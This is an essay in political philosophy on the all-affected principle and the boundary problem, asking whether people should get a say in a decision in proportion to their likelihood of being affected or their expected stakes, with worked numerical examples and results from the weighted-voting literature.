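# Weighting People by Their Probability of Being Affected by a Decision

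## The all-affected principle and why the outcome decides who is affected

The all-affected principle in democratic theory holds that a person should have a say in a collective decision if and only if the decision affects her interests. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, call this a generic version, because theorists disagree about which decisions and which interests it covers. The principle is also hard to apply because who is affected often depends on what the voters decide, which nobody knows when the list of voters is drawn up. One proposed solution is to give people a say according to how likely the decision is, before the vote, to affect them.

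### The boundary problem

In political theory, the demos is the set of people entitled to take part in a collective decision, and the boundary problem is the question of who belongs to it. A vote cannot settle this question, because someone would first have to decide who may vote, which is the same question.

Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021), in *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos*, break this regress into two claims. The first is that a decision is democratic only if its rules, including the rule about who votes, were set by an earlier democratic decision, whose own rules were set by a still earlier one, and so on without end. The second is that nobody can hold an infinite series of votes. Together the two claims would make democracy impossible, so Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson reject the first. They imagine a monarch who, just before giving up power, lays down fair rules of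 debate and voting that the people never voted on and would have voted down. If the people then debate under those rules and reach a unanimous decision, that decision still seems democratic. The example is convincing, but it shows only that the boundaries of the demos need not come from a vote. It leaves open where they should run, which Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson think can be settled by whatever makes democracy valuable.

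The all-affected principle is a popular answer of that kind. Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, trace it to a maxim in the Codex of Justinian, a collection of Roman law: "What touches all similarly must be approved by all." Its modern influence owes much to the political scientist Robert Dahl, who proposed in 1970 that everyone affected by a government's decisions should have the right to participate in that government. Dahl thought this was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he almost immediately raised doubts about it. For example, a Latin American friend had told him, half-seriously, that his people should vote in United States elections because what happened there mattered so much to his own country.

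The usual ground for the principle is personal autonomy. On this view, people should direct their own lives, and when a decision has to be collective, they should at least share in making it. Angell and Huseby take this view, while noting that one could also defend the principle by its effects on welfare. But Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson argue in a companion paper, *Why the all-affected principle is groundless* (2021), that self-government, the protection of interests and welfare all fail to explain why being affected should bring a right to take part, and they look for other reasons. Autonomy does at least make sense of both halves of "if and only if", because a person has less control over her life when others settle her affairs without her, and also when many people with nothing at stake can outvote her.

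### When the vote settles who should have voted

Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, illustrates the difficulty with a decision between just two options. One would significantly change only A's situation, and the other only B's. Suppose a person counts as affected only if the decision actually changes her situation. Then if the first option wins, A alone should have decided, and if the second wins, B alone should have. So nobody can tell which of them has the right to vote until the vote is over.

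Lagerspetz leaves the options abstract, but they could be two sites for a rubbish dump, an east site beside A's house and a west site beside B's. Each neighbour wants the dump beside the other's house. If A votes alone, she picks the west site, which affects only B, so she had no right to make the decision. If B votes alone, he picks the east site, which affects only A, so he had no right to make it either. If both vote, one of them will turn out to have had no claim to a vote, whichever site they choose, so none of these electorates matches the people the decision affects.

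Now replace the dump with a park that each of them wants nearby. A, voting alone, puts the park beside her own house and proves to be the only person affected, so the result confirms her right to decide. But the same would have held of B, and the principle gives no reason to prefer either of these one-person electorates to the other. (Lagerspetz himself takes it as clear that only harms can create a right to participate, which would leave the dump as the case that counts.)

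Waiting for the result would not help, because the result depends on who voted. This problem is decision-dependence, in which who is affected can depend on which option wins, and therefore on who did the choosing. It arises where the options fall on different people, as in siting a dump or dividing a budget. It does not arise when a town chooses between two levels of a toll that the same drivers will pay either way, since the vote does not change who is affected.

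Most people would say that both A and B have an interest in where the dump goes, including the one who escapes it. Lagerspetz agrees, and attributes the exclusion of that person to a purely causal notion of being affected. On the standard accounts of causation, something that did not happen cannot be part of a causal chain, so the neighbour who escapes the dump does not count as affected, however much she stood to lose.

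The all-subjected principle avoids this difficulty by giving a vote to everyone bound by a government's laws, whether or not a particular decision changes their lives. Officials can therefore list the voters before anyone proposes a law. The political theorist Ludvig Beckman similarly argues that everyone within a jurisdiction is equally subject to its authority and therefore equally affected, so the demos can be known in advance. Lagerspetz replies that this is true only by stipulation. As a middle-aged academic with little property, he finds that many laws of his own country, Finland, make no practical difference to him, while some foreign laws may affect him as much as Finnish ones do.

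Owen (2012), in *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos*, defends the "actually affected" reading of the all-affected principle against what he calls the "incoherence argument". But he uses the principle to identify the people to whom decision-makers owe a justification, and the people who should decide whether to found a political community. Once the community exists, he uses a version of the all-subjected principle to determine who votes. His defence therefore offers little to anyone who hoped to use the all-affected principle to pick the voters for particular decisions in an existing state.

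### Including everyone possibly affected

The "incoherence argument" that Owen resists comes from the political theorist Robert Goodin. In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, Goodin (2007) answered the difficulty by widening the principle to everyone the decision could possibly affect. This works well for the dump because either site is possible, so A and B both vote, and both can know beforehand that they have a vote.

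The group of affected people widens further because the ballot could have included options other than the two sites. Lagerspetz observes that any resource, such as a dollar or an hour of somebody's time, could always have gone to some other use, and each other use would have affected other people. Goodin accepts the consequence that, in the words Lagerspetz quotes, we should in principle "give virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world".

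Lagerspetz objects that the principle then no longer serves its purpose. People adopted it hoping it would justify boundaries between groups of decision-makers, and on Goodin's reading the ideal contains no boundaries at all. Goodin grants that the ideal is impractical and suggests looking for feasible arrangements that come close to it, but Lagerspetz finds no way to measure closeness. If all of humankind cannot take a decision together, it does not follow that the next largest body, say the citizens of one state, should take it. The reasons against a world vote may also be reasons against a national one, and a single village might be the better choice. Any workable scheme has to draw lines, and on the possible reading those lines have to come from some other principle.

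A defender of the wide reading could reply that extra voters do no harm, as Goodin says on the assumption that people vote only on their interests. Lagerspetz tests this claim on a decision that affects a thousand people, but in which a million unaffected people may also vote. On Goodin's account, the million have no reason to favour either side, so they vote at random, their votes roughly cancel out, and the thousand decide. Lagerspetz answers that real people also vote from prejudice, mistaken or trivial interests, and preferences about how others should live, so the thousand would govern themselves only as long as the million happened to let them.

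Even if unaffected people vote at random, as Goodin assumes, their votes can't be relied on to cancel out. A million random votes almost never split exactly in half. The gap between the two sides has a standard deviation (a measure of its typical distance from the average) of 1,000 votes, which is the size of the whole affected group. If the thousand affected people all voted the same way, they would still lose about one time in six. If they divided 600 to 400, their majority would lose about two times in five. (These calculations are not Lagerspetz's.) The million could stay at home, as Lagerspetz says they should if they truly had nothing at stake, but then giving them the vote would have achieved nothing.

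### Between "actually" and "possibly"

The "actually affected" reading can't identify the electorate in time for the vote, and the "possibly affected" reading yields nearly the same electorate every time. Both leave out the fact that some effects are much more likely than others, which people ordinarily know before a decision. Angell and Huseby list "probably affected" as a third reading but don't take a side among the three. Lagerspetz already includes the idea in his statement of the principle, under which competent adults have an equal right to participate if and only if a decision is "likely" to affect their interests significantly. He discusses most of the other qualifications in that sentence but doesn't comment on "likely".

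Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, also looks for a middle ground, finding the standard version and the possible version equally implausible. He would include everyone affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that the state has the legal authority and the capacity to take. His earlier dissertation, *The All-Affected Principle and its Critics* (2017), extends this to the foreseeable consequences of not deciding, which brings back the people whom a purely causal notion leaves out. It also addresses the objection that a demos of affected people would keep changing its membership. A demos tied to the state's powers should change less, since those powers stay much the same from one vote to the next. Foreseeability is a looser idea than probability, though, because a one per cent chance of a flood and a ninety per cent chance are both foreseeable.

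Goodin has since taken likelihood into account too. In *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), his chapter in a book edited by Fung and Gray, he asks why it ever seemed right to vote with one's neighbours. He answers that living close together tends to make people's dealings with one another more frequent, wider in range, deeper and more certain, and that these four features matter morally while distance as such does not. He still concludes that many people abroad should have a vote. But because certainty comes in degrees, an electorate based on it need not treat a remote possibility like a near-inevitable effect.

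To speak of likelihood with any precision takes a few terms from probability theory, and the dump will serve to explain them. Suppose now that the only harm a dump can do is to foul the well of the house beside it, and that it may or may not do so. Before the vote, an observer who knows the town puts the chance that the east site wins at 70 per cent and the chance that the west site wins at 30 per cent. If the east site wins, A's well has a 50 per cent chance of going bad. If the west site wins, B's well has a 90 per cent chance, because the ground there is sandier. These last two figures are conditional probabilities: each is the probability of one thing on the supposition that another has happened. To find the overall chance that A suffers, one multiplies the chance of each result by the chance of harm given that result, and adds:

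0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.35

For B the same sum is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, so A has a 35 per cent chance of harm and B has a 27 per cent chance.

An expected value is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If a new well has a 0.35 probability of costing A $1,000 and a 0.27 probability of costing B $2,000, A's expected loss is 0.35 × $1,000 = $350 and B's is 0.27 × $2,000 = $540. A is more likely to lose money, but B's expected loss is larger, so it matters a good deal whether probability or expected loss determines a person's share of the vote.

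All these figures are ex ante, meaning they are based on what people know before the decision. An ex post judgement is based on what happened afterwards. Suppose the east site wins and A's well stays clean. Ex post, the dump has harmed nobody, so on the "actually affected" reading neither neighbour had any claim to vote. The ex ante figure of 35 per cent was still not mistaken, because it described A's risk before the vote. On the "possibly affected" reading, A and B both vote, as does anyone else with a chance of being affected above zero, even one in a million.

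Estimating the 50 and 90 per cent figures requires knowledge of soil and wells. The 70 per cent figure is a forecast of the vote, which the observer cannot make without some idea of who will be voting.

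## What it means to weight people by their likelihood of being affected

Giving people a say according to how likely a decision is to affect them could mean any of three rules. In what follows, p is the probability, judged before the vote, that the decision will affect a person's interests.

An inclusion threshold sets a minimum probability, t. Everyone whose p is at least t gets one full vote, and everyone else gets nothing. A likelihood weight makes a person's share of the vote proportional to p, whatever the size of the effect, so that her share is her own p divided by the sum of everybody's. An expected stake also takes in the size of the effect, s. Her share is then her own p × s divided by the sum of everybody's p × s. (If the decision could affect her in several ways, the expected value of all the effects takes the place of p × s.)

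One can also weight people by stakes alone, meaning the size of the effect on them if it happens, with no discount for the chance that it won't. In the dump example, A had a 35 per cent chance of losing $1,000 and B had a 27 per cent chance of losing $2,000. The rules divide the vote between them as follows:

| Rule | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion threshold, t = 0.30 | 100% | 0% |
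| Inclusion threshold, t = 0.25 | 50% | 50% |
| Likelihood weight | 56% | 44% |
| Expected stake | 39% | 61% |
| Stake with no discount | 33% | 67% |

With a threshold, a small change in t can move a person from no vote to an equal vote. If t is barely above zero, the threshold rule becomes Goodin's rule that everyone possibly affected should vote. If t is 1, nobody votes on the dump, because neither neighbour is certain to suffer. Expected stakes give the same shares as likelihood weights when the effect would be equally large for everyone, and the same shares as undiscounted stakes when everyone is equally likely to be affected.

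### Weighting by stakes

Angell and Huseby defend weighting by stakes, which they call the "Independent Proportionality Criterion". On this criterion, a person's share of the vote on a decision should match her share of the decision's total effect on everyone. The effect on her depends on how many of her interests the decision affects, how important they are to her, and how much it changes them.

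Angell and Huseby's main example has three people, A, B and C, voting on three proposals. Each proposal matters immensely to a different person, who supports it, and very little to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, every proposal loses two to one. If each supporter has more at stake in her proposal than the other two have combined, she holds more than half the votes on it under the criterion, and all three proposals pass. Each person then gets her way on the proposal that matters most to her, which Angell and Huseby take as a gain in control over her own life.

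One objection is that rich people would get more votes because they have more property for a decision to affect. Angell and Huseby answer that the money at stake doesn't measure the strength of an interest. A few poor people who stand to lose a site on which their way of life depends may together have a stronger claim than a billionaire protecting an investment. This is a fair answer about any one decision, but Angell and Huseby concede that some rich people would still have more influence overall because they have more interests.

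Goodin and the political theorist Ana Tanasoca would prevent this by giving everyone the same total voting power to spread over all the decisions that affect them. Angell and Huseby reply with the example of Albert, who votes in France, and Brita, who votes in Sweden. Both fall in love with Australians and so acquire an interest in Australia's border rules. Because France is the more powerful country, Albert already has more power over the world than Brita. Equalizing their totals would therefore mean giving him a smaller vote in Australia, although its rules matter just as much to him. That seems unfair, which is why Angell and Huseby make their criterion "independent", meaning that it applies to each decision separately. Anyone who weights votes by likelihood must also choose between treating each decision separately and fixing each person's total. Someone who lives on a flood plain beside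 an airport is likely to be affected by many decisions, so she would have a large total say unless it were capped.

Angell and Huseby don't choose between "actually", "probably" and "possibly" affected, so they leave open how to treat an effect that may not happen. If "affected" means "probably affected", officials could use probability only to decide who votes, and then weight those people by their stakes. Or they could weight people by their probability of being affected multiplied by their stakes, which gives their expected stakes.

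### Who comes near each rule

Lagerspetz's version of the all-affected principle includes people who are "likely" to be affected but doesn't explain "likely", so it sets a threshold for inclusion without giving a number. Everyone who qualifies has an equal right, so a person with a 60 per cent chance of being affected has the same right as a person with a 90 per cent chance. Hultin Rosenberg's test of foreseeable consequences also either includes a person or doesn't.

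No prominent theorist seems to defend weighting people by their likelihood of being affected. In *A Life Plan Principle of Voting Rights*, Angell (2019) identifies the two leading principles of inclusion. Goodin's includes everyone possibly affected, and the other includes everyone subject to the law. Neither gives people more say when they are more likely to be affected. Goodin comes closest in *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, where he appeals to the certainty of people's dealings with one another, but he uses it to decide who belongs in an electorate, not how much each vote should count.

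Goodin grants that it may seem natural under the all-affected principle to make votes proportional to stakes. He prefers equal votes for a body that decides many different things, because each person will have a lot at stake in some decisions and little in others, and the differences should roughly even out. He says this reasoning fails for a body with a single purpose, such as a water board, where the same people may have the most at stake every time. The same would apply to people's likelihood of being affected, so weighting votes by likelihood would be most useful for single decisions and specialized bodies.

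The first of the four papers in Zimmermann's thesis, *Democratic enfranchisement beyond citizenship* (2018), is about "narrow possibilism". Judging by its name, this is the view that only some merely possible effects give people a say. Zimmermann (2017) argues for a limit of this kind in *Economic Participation Rights and the All-Affected Principle*. She holds that a state can affect a person's interests merely by being able to coerce her whenever it likes, even if it never does, because she has to plan her life around what it might do. One of her examples is people who live just outside a state's border, or on land that the state intends to occupy. The threat must be non-trivial, meaning that defying it would leave the person much worse off.

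This limit depends on the kind of effect and the burden it imposes, with no mention of its probability. If one border village had a 5 per cent chance of annexation and another had a 50 per cent chance, both would have to live with the threat, and Zimmermann's argument doesn't imply that the second village's claim is ten times as strong.

Her argument also makes p harder to define, because a risk can change a person's life before any harm occurs. Suppose A would buy a water filter as soon as the town chose the east site, whether or not her well later went bad. The town has a 70 per cent chance of choosing that site, so A has a 70 per cent chance of paying for a filter but a 35 per cent chance of the dump fouling her well. Anyone using likelihood weights would have to say which of these effects counts.

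### The argument from autonomy

A defender of likelihood weights could start from the value that Angell and Huseby put behind the all-affected principle, and argue in four steps:

1. People should direct their own lives, and should share in making the collective decisions that affect them.
2. The more a decision affects a person's life, the larger her share should be.
3. Officials have to assign the shares before the vote, when they can know only how likely the decision is to affect each person.
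4. An effect that may not happen justifies a smaller share than the same effect would if it were certain, in proportion to its probability.

It follows that if a decision could affect two people equally but is twice as likely to affect one of them, that person should have twice the say.

Angell and Huseby argue for the first two steps, and the third is hard to deny. A modified version of their example gives the fourth some support. Suppose each of the three proposals has a 90 per cent chance of affecting its supporter and a 5 per cent chance of affecting each of its two opponents, and that any effect would be equally large. Weighting votes by likelihood gives the supporter 90 per cent of the vote, so her proposal passes, and an average of 0.9 affected people per proposal get the result they voted for. With equal votes, the proposal fails and the average is 0.1. When nobody knows whom a decision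 will affect, giving more votes to people who are more likely to be affected makes it more probable that those who are affected get the result they voted for.

But the second step of the argument is that the size of an effect matters, so when effects differ in size, the four steps together support weighting people by their expected stakes. They support weighting by likelihood alone only if the effects are equally large or nobody can measure their size.

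The best practical case for likelihood weights is that stakes are hard to measure. Goodin warns that if officials ask people how much they have at stake, people will exaggerate to get more votes. An engineer can test the soil beside a well, but she has no similar test for how much the owner would mind losing it. Likelihood weights also treat a rich landowner and a poor tenant alike if they face the same chance of harm, which removes some of the worry about wealth. These are reasons to settle for likelihood weights when expected stakes can't be measured, but they have little to do with autonomy.

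### The argument from equal consideration

Another argument starts from the idea that everyone's interests deserve equal consideration, which people usually take to require one person, one vote. The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey, whom Angell and Huseby quote with approval, reply that this follows only if people have roughly equal stakes. Where stakes differ widely, equal votes let people with less at stake outvote those with more, and "greater stakes will be buried under lesser stakes".

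(Brighouse and Fleurbaey go on to measure stakes by a theory of social justice, so that people who have less than they are due get more votes. Angell and Huseby object that this confuses how much a decision affects someone with how well off she already is, and that badly-off voters may not vote for just policies anyway.)

To get from stakes to likelihood, the argument also needs the premise that considering people's interests equally means discounting each interest by the chance that the decision won't affect it. A sensible person treats her own interests this way. If she faces two equally serious dangers and one is ten times as likely as the other, she'll put far more effort into preventing the more likely one.

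The premise is weaker when the dangers fall on different people. A person who accepts a small risk for her own convenience enjoys the convenience, but if a town accepts a small risk to B's well for the convenience of others, B may bear the whole loss and get nothing in return. Zimmermann also argues that leaving an affected person out denies her the public recognition as an equal that a democracy owes her. Someone who receives a quarter of a vote might reasonably feel the same slight. An inclusion threshold avoids this among the people it admits, since they all get a full vote, but it completely denies that recognition to everyone below the threshold.

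Both arguments therefore give some reason to count likelihood, if one accepts the step that discounts uncertain effects, but neither gives a reason to count only likelihood.

### Traffic noise and a small chance of death

The difference matters most when a likely effect is small and an unlikely one is very large. Suppose a town is deciding whether to build a road. If it does, Nora is certain to hear a little more traffic, and Max, who crosses the route on foot, has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being killed. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that everyone expects the town to build the road and that it would affect no one else.

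Nora is sure to suffer a minor nuisance, and Max has a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing his life. Any inclusion threshold above 1 in 100,000 gives Nora a vote and Max none. Weighting votes by likelihood does almost the same, since Nora gets 99.999 per cent of the vote. That is very hard to accept, because Max has practically no say in a decision that might kill him.

Weighting people by their undiscounted stakes has the opposite fault, because it would let remote dangers determine nearly every decision. Suppose the noise is as bad for Nora as losing $200, and the town values a death at $10 million. Max's stake is then 50,000 times Nora's, so he gets 99.998 per cent of the vote even though he will almost certainly be unharmed.

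Max's expected stake is $10 million ÷ 100,000 = $100 and Nora's is $200, so weighting by expected stakes gives him a third of the vote and her two thirds. If the noise were only as bad as losing $50, he would get two thirds. Their shares are equal when death is exactly 100,000 times as bad as the noise. Money may not capture what Max could lose, especially if voting is meant to protect people's control over their own lives, which death ends. But the shares at least depend on how bad each effect is, as they should.

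A defender of likelihood weights could reply that only significant effects count, as Lagerspetz says, and that a little extra noise isn't significant. Nora then gets no vote, and Max's share rises from 0.001 per cent to the entire vote. But this result depends on where somebody draws the line for "significant". If the noise is just loud enough to cross that line, Max's share falls back to almost nothing. Likelihood weights are therefore plausible only where the possible effects are roughly similar in size, as when a town decides which of several similar streets to dig up.

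### The forms a say can take

So far a "say" has meant a share of the vote, but the all-affected principle doesn't require that. Fung and Gray describe its appeal in terms of the ability to influence a decision. Zimmermann treats the right to participate as an abstract right that can take several forms, including voting, standing for office, peaceful protest, strikes and boycotts. The forms of participation a person should have depend on how the decision affects her.

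Officials can't allocate some of these in proportion to probability, because a boycott, for example, can't be divided into shares. Others would work with an inclusion threshold. In participatory budgeting, which began in Porto Alegre, Brazil, in the late 1980s, residents discuss local needs in neighbourhood assemblies and then appoint representatives to allocate public money. Zimmermann suggests that towns on either side of a national border could run a joint scheme, for instance on environmental protection. The towns could open the assemblies to anyone whose chance of being affected was high enough, whichever side of the border they lived on.

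A drawback of weighted voting is that someone can have a large share of the vote but no influence on the outcome. In the dump example, weighting by likelihood gives B 44 per cent of the vote, but A has the other 56 per cent and wins whenever the two disagree. If the town instead picked one of them by lottery to make the decision, using the same percentages as their chances, B would have a 44 per cent chance of deciding.

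The same method could fill a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group that studies a question and makes a decision or recommendation. Suppose a new chemical plant is certain to affect 1,000 people and has a 1 per cent chance of affecting each of another 100,000. The probabilities in each group add up to 1,000, so an assembly of 100 would have about 50 members from each. Anyone in the first group would have a 1 in 20 chance of a seat, and anyone in the second a 1 in 2,000 chance. Each member would have a full vote and a full chance to speak. This avoids the insult of a fractional vote, but most people in both groups would have no seat.

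A right to be heard is harder to divide. Officials could give some people longer to speak than others, but they either hear someone or they don't, so an inclusion threshold fits better than a weight. That threshold can also be much lower than one for voting, because an extra speaker takes up time without outvoting anybody. Zimmermann argues for including affected people partly because they inform the others about their interests, and Max may know things about that crossing that nobody else does, however small his risk. A hearing does less to address her other concern, that people without a vote cannot make anyone take their interests into account.

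Finally, the weights could apply to preferences that someone else combines without a vote. A planner might estimate how strongly each neighbour would object to a fouled well, multiply by a weight and choose the site with the smaller total. Likelihood weights make more sense here than in a vote, because the preferences already reflect the size of the effect. If A's objection is worth $1,000 and B's $2,000, multiplying each by that person's probability of being affected gives their expected stake. If the planner used expected stakes as the weights, she would count size twice, and B's share of the total would rise from 61 to 76 per cent. She could also count probability twice. If she asked A and B what they would pay to keep the dump away, their answers would already reflect the chance that it never fouls a well, and multiplying by the probability that it does would understate both risks.

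## How likelihood and stakes combine in a weighted vote

In the road example, Nora's and Max's shares of the vote looked sensible only when the town multiplied each person's probability of being affected by the size of the effect. In *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), Brighouse and Fleurbaey proved a theorem that helps to explain why. The theorem is about effects that are certain, but it extends easily to uncertain ones.

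### Votes that add up people's interests

Suppose a group is choosing between two options, x and y. Let I(x) be a number for how well a person's interests fare under x, and let f be a function that turns this number into the value society places on it. The function always rises, so every gain counts, but it may flatten out, so that the same gain counts for more when it goes to someone badly off. Prioritarianism is the view that society should maximize the sum of these values. If f is a straight line, this becomes utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's interests.

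Brighouse and Fleurbaey give each person a voting weight of |f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|, which is how much the choice matters to her, whichever option she prefers. If everyone votes for the option that is better for her, the option with the greater weight of votes is also the one with the larger sum of f(I). The proof takes four steps:

1. Anyone who votes for x has a weight of f(I(x)) − f(I(y)), which is her gain if x wins.
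2. Anyone who votes for y has a weight of f(I(y)) − f(I(x)), which is her loss if x wins.
3. So x wins exactly when its supporters' total gain is larger than its opponents' total loss.
4. That happens exactly when the sum of f(I(x)) over everybody is larger than the sum of f(I(y)).

For example, suppose f is the square root, and x would raise Ann from 4 to 16 and lower Bill from 100 to 81. Bill loses 19 and Ann gains only 12, but Ann's square root rises from 2 to 4 and Bill's falls from 10 to 9. Ann therefore outvotes Bill by 2 to 1, and x raises the sum of square roots from 12 to 13. If f were a straight line, Bill would win by 19 to 12.

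This kind of vote ranks options by a single number, so the ranking can't be circular. With equal votes, one majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. Equal votes can also defeat every proposal in a series of referendums even though everybody would prefer to pass them all, as in the earlier example of three people and three proposals. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's weights prevent this too, because an outcome that everyone prefers always has the larger sum.

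The theorem requires officials to work out the weights separately for each pair of options. Someone may care a great deal about the choice between A and B but hardly at all about the choice between B and C, and an average weight would be wrong for both votes. The theorem also concerns the weight of a person's vote, which can differ from her power to change the result. For example, a voter with one vote who faces three others with two votes each can never change the result. Brighouse and Fleurbaey still prefer to match weights to stakes, partly because weight and power are nearly the same in a large electorate.

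### Adding uncertainty

The theorem extends to uncertain consequences if we replace f(I(x)) with its expected value given that x wins. A person's weight is then the difference between her expected values under the two options. If each person votes for the option with the higher expected value for her, the four steps still hold, and the option with the higher expected total wins. This is true whether the risks are independent or would affect everyone at once, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. The probabilities are conditional on each option winning, so nobody has to forecast the vote to calculate them.

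When an option has only one possible effect on a person and f is a straight line, her weight is simply her expected stake.

If f is curved, though, people may not vote as the theorem assumes. Suppose f is the square root again, and Ann must choose between a certain 36 and an even chance of 0 or 100. She may well vote for the gamble, because it gives her 50 on average. But the average square root is 6 for the certain option and only 5 for the gamble, so the theorem assumes she votes for the certain option, with a weight of 1. Officials could avoid this mismatch by averaging first and applying f afterwards. The weighted vote would then favour the option that gives people the better prospects, with no extra priority for those who turn out to be unlucky. The examples below avoid the problem by using a straight line for f.

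People may also disagree with the officials about the probabilities. Brighouse and Fleurbaey see nothing wrong with letting people vote according to conflicting beliefs if all of them are reasonably informed. But the officials' beliefs then determine how much each vote counts, while the voters' beliefs determine which option it supports, so the winning option may not have the highest expected total by anyone's estimates.

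### A plant that likelihood weights would approve

In an invented example, a town is voting on a power plant that would certainly take 1 unit from each of 100 neighbours and give 0.5 units to each of 5,000 customers. Each of 10,000 people living downwind would have a 0.1 per cent chance of losing 1,000 units.

| Group | Vote | Total likelihood weight | Total expected stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 neighbours | Against | 100 | 100 |
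| 10,000 people downwind | Against | 10 | 10,000 |
| 5,000 customers | For | 5,000 | 2,500 |

The plant wins by 5,000 to 110 when votes are weighted by likelihood, but loses by 10,100 to 2,500 when they are weighted by expected stakes. Since the plant would on average do about four times as much harm as good, weighting by likelihood gives the wrong result by the theorem's standard.

Equal votes would have led to the right decision, rejecting the plant by 10,100 people to 5,000. Each person downwind has an expected loss of 1 unit, the same as each neighbour, so a full vote reflects her stake far better than a thousandth of a vote. In this case, ignoring likelihood would have been better than weighting votes by likelihood without considering the size of the effect.

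### When likelihood weights are enough

Likelihood weights and expected stakes always pick the same winner when every effect would be equally large, because multiplying everyone's weight by the same number doesn't change anyone's share. For example, if every gain and loss from the plant were 1 unit, the expected stakes would also be 5,000 to 110, and the town would be right to build it.

If effects differ in size, the rules can disagree, as they did over the dump, but they don't always. The customers' total likelihood weight is about 45 times that of the plant's opponents. Likelihood weights would therefore have given the right answer if the average effect on an affected opponent had been less than about 45 times the effect on a customer, but it was about 184 times as large.

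A result about committees gives some idea of how much likelihood weights lose over many votes. In *Welfare ordering of voting weight allocations*, Kikuchi (2022) studied committees whose members represent groups of different sizes, and found that with many groups, the expected benefit of the vote is proportional to the cosine of the angle between the list of voting weights and the list of group sizes. The cosine is 1 when the weights are proportional to the sizes, and falls as they get further from proportional.

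The same formula works for individuals if their expected stakes replace group sizes, though this use of it and the figures below are not Kikuchi's. Suppose each person is equally likely to be on either side, independently of the others, and the size of an effect is unrelated to its probability. If the effect would be 1 unit for half of them and 3 units for the other half, weighting votes by likelihood gives 89 per cent of the benefit of weighting them by expected stakes. If it would be 1,000 units for one person in a hundred and 1 unit for everyone else, weighting by likelihood gives only 11 per cent. Equal votes do worse in both cases, unless everyone is equally likely to be affected.

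The result for the plant was different because its large effects were also unlikely. The low probability of these effects partly offsets their size, so people's expected stakes are closer to equal. Likelihood weights are therefore least reliable for rare disasters.

### People who might gain or lose

So far each person has known whether she would gain or lose. Now suppose a new tram stop outside Rosa's shop is equally likely to earn her 10 units by bringing in customers or to cost her 10 by removing parking. The expected size of the effect is 10, but the expected effect is 0, because the possible gain and loss cancel. Which should determine her weight?

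Her weight should depend on what she will know when she votes. If she won't know whether the stop would help or harm her, her weight should be zero, because she has no reason to prefer either side and a weight of 10 would add 10 units to one side at random. If she will find out before the vote, her weight should be 10, because she will have 10 units at stake and her vote will show which side they belong on.

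Economists have worked out the best weights for people who know which side they are on. In *On the Weights of Nations*, Barberà and Jackson (2006) studied unions where each country sends one representative. They showed that the best rule weights each vote by the country's expected benefit from getting its way, given how its representative voted. A yes and a no from the same country may therefore have different weights.

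The same applies to individuals. If Rosa had a 25 per cent chance of gaining 30 and a 75 per cent chance of losing 10, the expected effect on her would be 0 and its expected size would be 15. But her vote would show whether she stood to gain 30 or lose 10, so a weight of 15 would be wrong either way.

Azrieli (2015), in *The Price of "One Person, One Vote"*, shows how to get the same results with a single weight for each person. Let a be a person's expected gain if she favours the proposal, and b her expected loss if she opposes it. The proposal should pass when its supporters' a's add up to more than its opponents' b's. If we add the supporters' b's to both sides, the test becomes whether the supporters' total of a + b is larger than everybody's total of b. So Rosa has a weight of 30 + 10 = 40 whichever way she votes, and the proposal passes if its supporters' combined weight is more than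 the sum of everybody's b's, which may not be half of the total weight.

The probability that she will favour the proposal doesn't appear in this formula. Officials should discount her weight for the probability that the proposal will affect her only if she still won't know whether it will when she votes. Suppose a blood test shows that the plant would harm exactly ten of the people downwind, and the other 9,990 stay at home on election day. If officials have already discounted everyone's weight for the 0.1 per cent risk, the ten have 10 units of weight between them and the plant wins by 2,500 to 110. Without the discount they have 10,000 and the plant loses by 10,100 to 2,500, although any unharmed person who voted out of spite would also have 1,000 units.

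A representative's vote may reveal only part of what voters know. In one of Barberà and Jackson's examples, two countries have one citizen each and a third has three, and every citizen is equally likely to favour either side. The best weight for the third country's representative is 1.5 rather than 3, because its citizens often disagree and the majority outnumbers the minority by only 1.5 on average. The best weights give an expected total benefit of 1.75, compared with 1.5 when the countries are weighted by population. By the same reasoning, a delegate for the people downwind should have more weight if they all want the same thing than if they are divided.

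Barberà and Jackson assume that preferences in different countries are independent, and Azrieli assumes the same of individuals. In the published version of his paper (2018), Azrieli explains that the strength of people's preferences can be correlated, as long as how much a person has at stake doesn't depend on who else is on her side. That condition could easily fail with the plant. If an inspection found that the fumes were worse than anyone had thought, more people would vote against the plant and each of them would have more to lose. A large no vote would then be evidence of higher stakes, but weights fixed in advance couldn't reflect it.

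Officials might try to improve on fixed weights by asking people how strongly they feel, despite Goodin's warning about exaggeration. In *Pareto Efficiency and Weighted Majority Rules*, Azrieli and Kim (2014) studied votes between two options, without payments and with independent preferences. They found that, among all rules that give people no reason to misreport their preferences, the one with the highest expected total benefit is again a weighted majority, with weights that reflect people's expected gains from getting their preferred option. Under these conditions, asking people how strongly they feel doesn't increase the expected total benefit.

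Azrieli also measures how much benefit is lost by giving everyone an equal vote. To illustrate with numbers that are not Azrieli's, suppose three people are each equally likely to favour either side, and their stakes are 4, 1 and 1. The best rule lets the first person decide, which gives an expected benefit of 4 compared with the opposite choice. Equal votes give 3, a quarter less. If all three stakes were 2, equal votes would lose nothing. The loss generally grows as stakes become more unequal, and it is small when one side is likely to win by a large margin. In the published version, Azrieli adds that equal votes are best if the same rule must be used for many decisions and nobody regularly has more at stake than others. This is close to Goodin's case for equal votes in general-purpose bodies.

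### More than two options

With more than two options, a separate set of weights for each pair soon becomes impractical. In *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2024) instead give each voter one weight for the whole election. They judge a voting rule by its distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the best option's total benefit to the winner's.

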